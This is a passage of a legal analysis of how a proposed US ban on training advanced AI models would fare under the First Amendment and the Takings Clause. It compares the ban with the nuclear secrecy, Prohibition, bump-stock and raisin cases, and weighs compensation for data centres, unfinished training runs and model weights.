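The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapons, as well as the materials for making them. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and said he had relied on public sources and interviews. The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop publication, arguing that the Act covered the information wherever it came from.

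Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction. He acknowledged that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it could help a country build a bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication might lead to nuclear war, and that press freedom would be of no use to the people killed. The magazine appealed. In September 1979, before the appeals court ruled, a newspaper in Madison published a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article.

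*United States v. Progressive* is one trial judge's preliminary ruling, which no higher court reviewed. The case also concerned publishing an article, and nobody argued that the First Amendment gave Morland a right to build a bomb in order to express himself.

The case would matter more if Congress banned the publication of training methods. Mark and Scher say that classifying private AI research would be a classic prior restraint, which the government could justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. A training ban that leaves research papers alone avoids most of that difficulty. A ban on posting weights online would fall somewhere between the two, because posting weights spreads information but also gives the recipient a working system.

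### When a ban takes property

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. The owner's usual remedy is money, so a successful claim would make a training ban expensive but would not stop it.

Peter Mugler built a brewery in Salina, Kansas, in 1877, when brewing was legal. Kansas then prohibited alcohol, and his building, worth $10,000 as a brewery, was worth no more than $2,500 for any other purpose. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that the state owed him no compensation. It reasoned that stopping an owner from using property in a way the legislature considers harmful is different from taking the property for public benefit.

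The Court applied the same idea to Congress in *Hamilton*, the wartime prohibition case. It found no taking of the company's whisky, partly because Congress had allowed more than seven months to sell it. Ruppert, the New York brewer, also lost, even though he had no such grace period for his weak beer.

Since *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), courts deciding whether the government must compensate an owner for a regulation have considered how much it costs the owner, how far it upsets reasonable investment expectations, and what kind of action the government took. Owners rarely win under this test. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a regulation that removes all economic value from land usually requires compensation. But it added that owners of goods for sale should expect that a new regulation might make those goods worthless.

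The rule is much stricter when the government takes goods for itself. In one year, a federal programme that limited the supply of raisins required growers to hand over 47% of their crop. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that this was a taking, even though a production limit might have cost the growers just as much. A training ban would limit production, so *Horne* mostly supports the government.

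### Bump stocks

The 2018 bump-stock rule gave owners 90 days to destroy the devices or hand them in, without payment. Owners and dealers sued for compensation. In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), the Federal Circuit rejected their claim, reasoning that the owners had never had a right to keep the devices because federal law already prohibited machine guns and the ATF had validly decided that bump stocks were machine guns.

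This reasoning looks doubtful after *Cargill*, in which the Supreme Court held that the ATF had misread the statute. It would also do little to defend an AI ban, because no federal law prohibited today's models when companies trained them.

The Fourth Circuit's decision in *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (2020) is more useful. The court upheld Maryland's own ban on bump stocks, and distinguished *Horne* because Maryland did not take the devices for itself or give them to anyone else. A judge who dissented in part thought the state should have to pay owners when it forces them to give up property they bought legally.

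The federal government has an extra problem in relying on *Mugler*, because judges often explain that decision by the states' police power. Congress has no such power, as The Volokh Conspiracy stresses. *Hamilton* largely answers this objection, because it upheld a federal ban without compensation. But the country was formally at war at the time, and a developer would argue that the ruling should not extend to ordinary peacetime regulation of commerce.

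### How the earlier bans treated existing stock

Congress avoided most takings claims over machine guns by letting owners keep and sell the guns they had registered before the ban. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of fissile material and revoked patents on bomb-making, but it promised just compensation for both. Drug owners are treated most harshly, since officers can seize unlawfully held Schedule I drugs as contraband without paying for them.

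The machine-gun approach would be the cheapest for AI, because companies could keep selling access to their existing models. But permitted weights, unlike old machine guns, can be copied, and a buyer could use them to help train a better model. Congress would need to restrict copying and further training for the exemption to resemble the 1986 freeze.

It is unclear from the sponsors' summaries how the bill would treat existing models. Its reported ban on possessing systems with precursor traits could affect models already on the market and would produce the most serious property claims.

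### Data centres, unfinished runs and weights

A data centre would keep much of its value under a training ban, because its owner could use the chips to run permitted models or rent them out for other work. If many companies did this at once, prices would fall and owners would lose more of that value. A claim for a partial loss would probably still fail, because Mugler received no compensation when his brewery lost three-quarters of its value.

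An unfinished training run is harder to value. A company stopped halfway through a run of 10^26 operations would have spent perhaps $70 million to $105 million renting chips to produce weights that might be of little use. If the pause were temporary, the company could save the weights and resume training later. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. The Court also suggested that judges should be especially sceptical of halts longer than a year. The bill's pause has no end date, and AI hardware and models lose value much faster than lakeside land.

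A company would have its strongest claim to compensation if the government ordered it to destroy finished weights, because it would lose everything it had made. The government could cite *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), in which Virginia ordered landowners to cut down healthy-looking cedar trees that carried a disease deadly to nearby apple orchards. The Supreme Court held that the state did not have to pay for the trees. That precedent would strongly support the government if courts accepted that the model was dangerous. It would be much weaker support if the model had only exceeded a compute threshold, because the owner could argue that nobody had shown it would harm anyone.

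If officials kept a copy of the weights for federal research or defence, *Horne* would apply much more directly. The government could then owe the weights' market value, which might be billions of dollars for a leading model.

Developers might also claim that disclosure rules take their trade secrets. The Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), but held that a company has no claim if it hands over data knowing that the law allows the government to disclose it. Elon Musk's xAI is making a takings claim against a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's description of its own datasets too general, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026).

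xAI also argues that the law compels it to speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, note that Bernal thought this claim might eventually succeed. A Ninth Circuit panel seemed sceptical of xAI's case on November 18 (Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*), and it had not ruled by November 28, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports. A plan sent confidentially to a federal regulator would raise fewer problems under either claim than one that companies had to publish.

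### Banning an established industry

In 1946 Congress could promise compensation cheaply, because the nuclear industry was almost entirely federal. Compensating today's AI companies would cost far more. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on AI data centres, according to a 2026 article in Tom's Hardware. Compensating them for even a tenth of that would cost more than $70 billion. In September, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

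Size alone does not give an industry a right to continue. National Prohibition closed most of a large, legal alcohol industry in 1920, and the government did not compensate its owners, though the Eighteenth Amendment gave them a year's notice after ratification. Prohibition is weaker evidence of what Congress may do by statute because it rested on a constitutional amendment.

The size of the AI industry matters more under *Penn Central*, because companies invested when federal law allowed them to train almost anything. Companies that build new facilities after Congress starts seriously considering a ban would find it harder to say that the ban surprised them. But a bill with little chance of passing is weak notice, and the White House has been telling companies the opposite.

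*Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, raises the practical objection that the bill would deprive Americans of real benefits and give China an advantage without removing the danger. This objection does not make the ban unconstitutional, but it gives companies allies in Congress, where the companies could seek exemptions or compensation that a court would not order.

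Congress could reduce the legal risk by giving notice before the ban takes effect, letting companies keep models that pass a safety review, and paying for weights it orders them to destroy. Notice is the hardest of these to offer because it gives developers a strong reason to finish their largest training runs before the ban begins.
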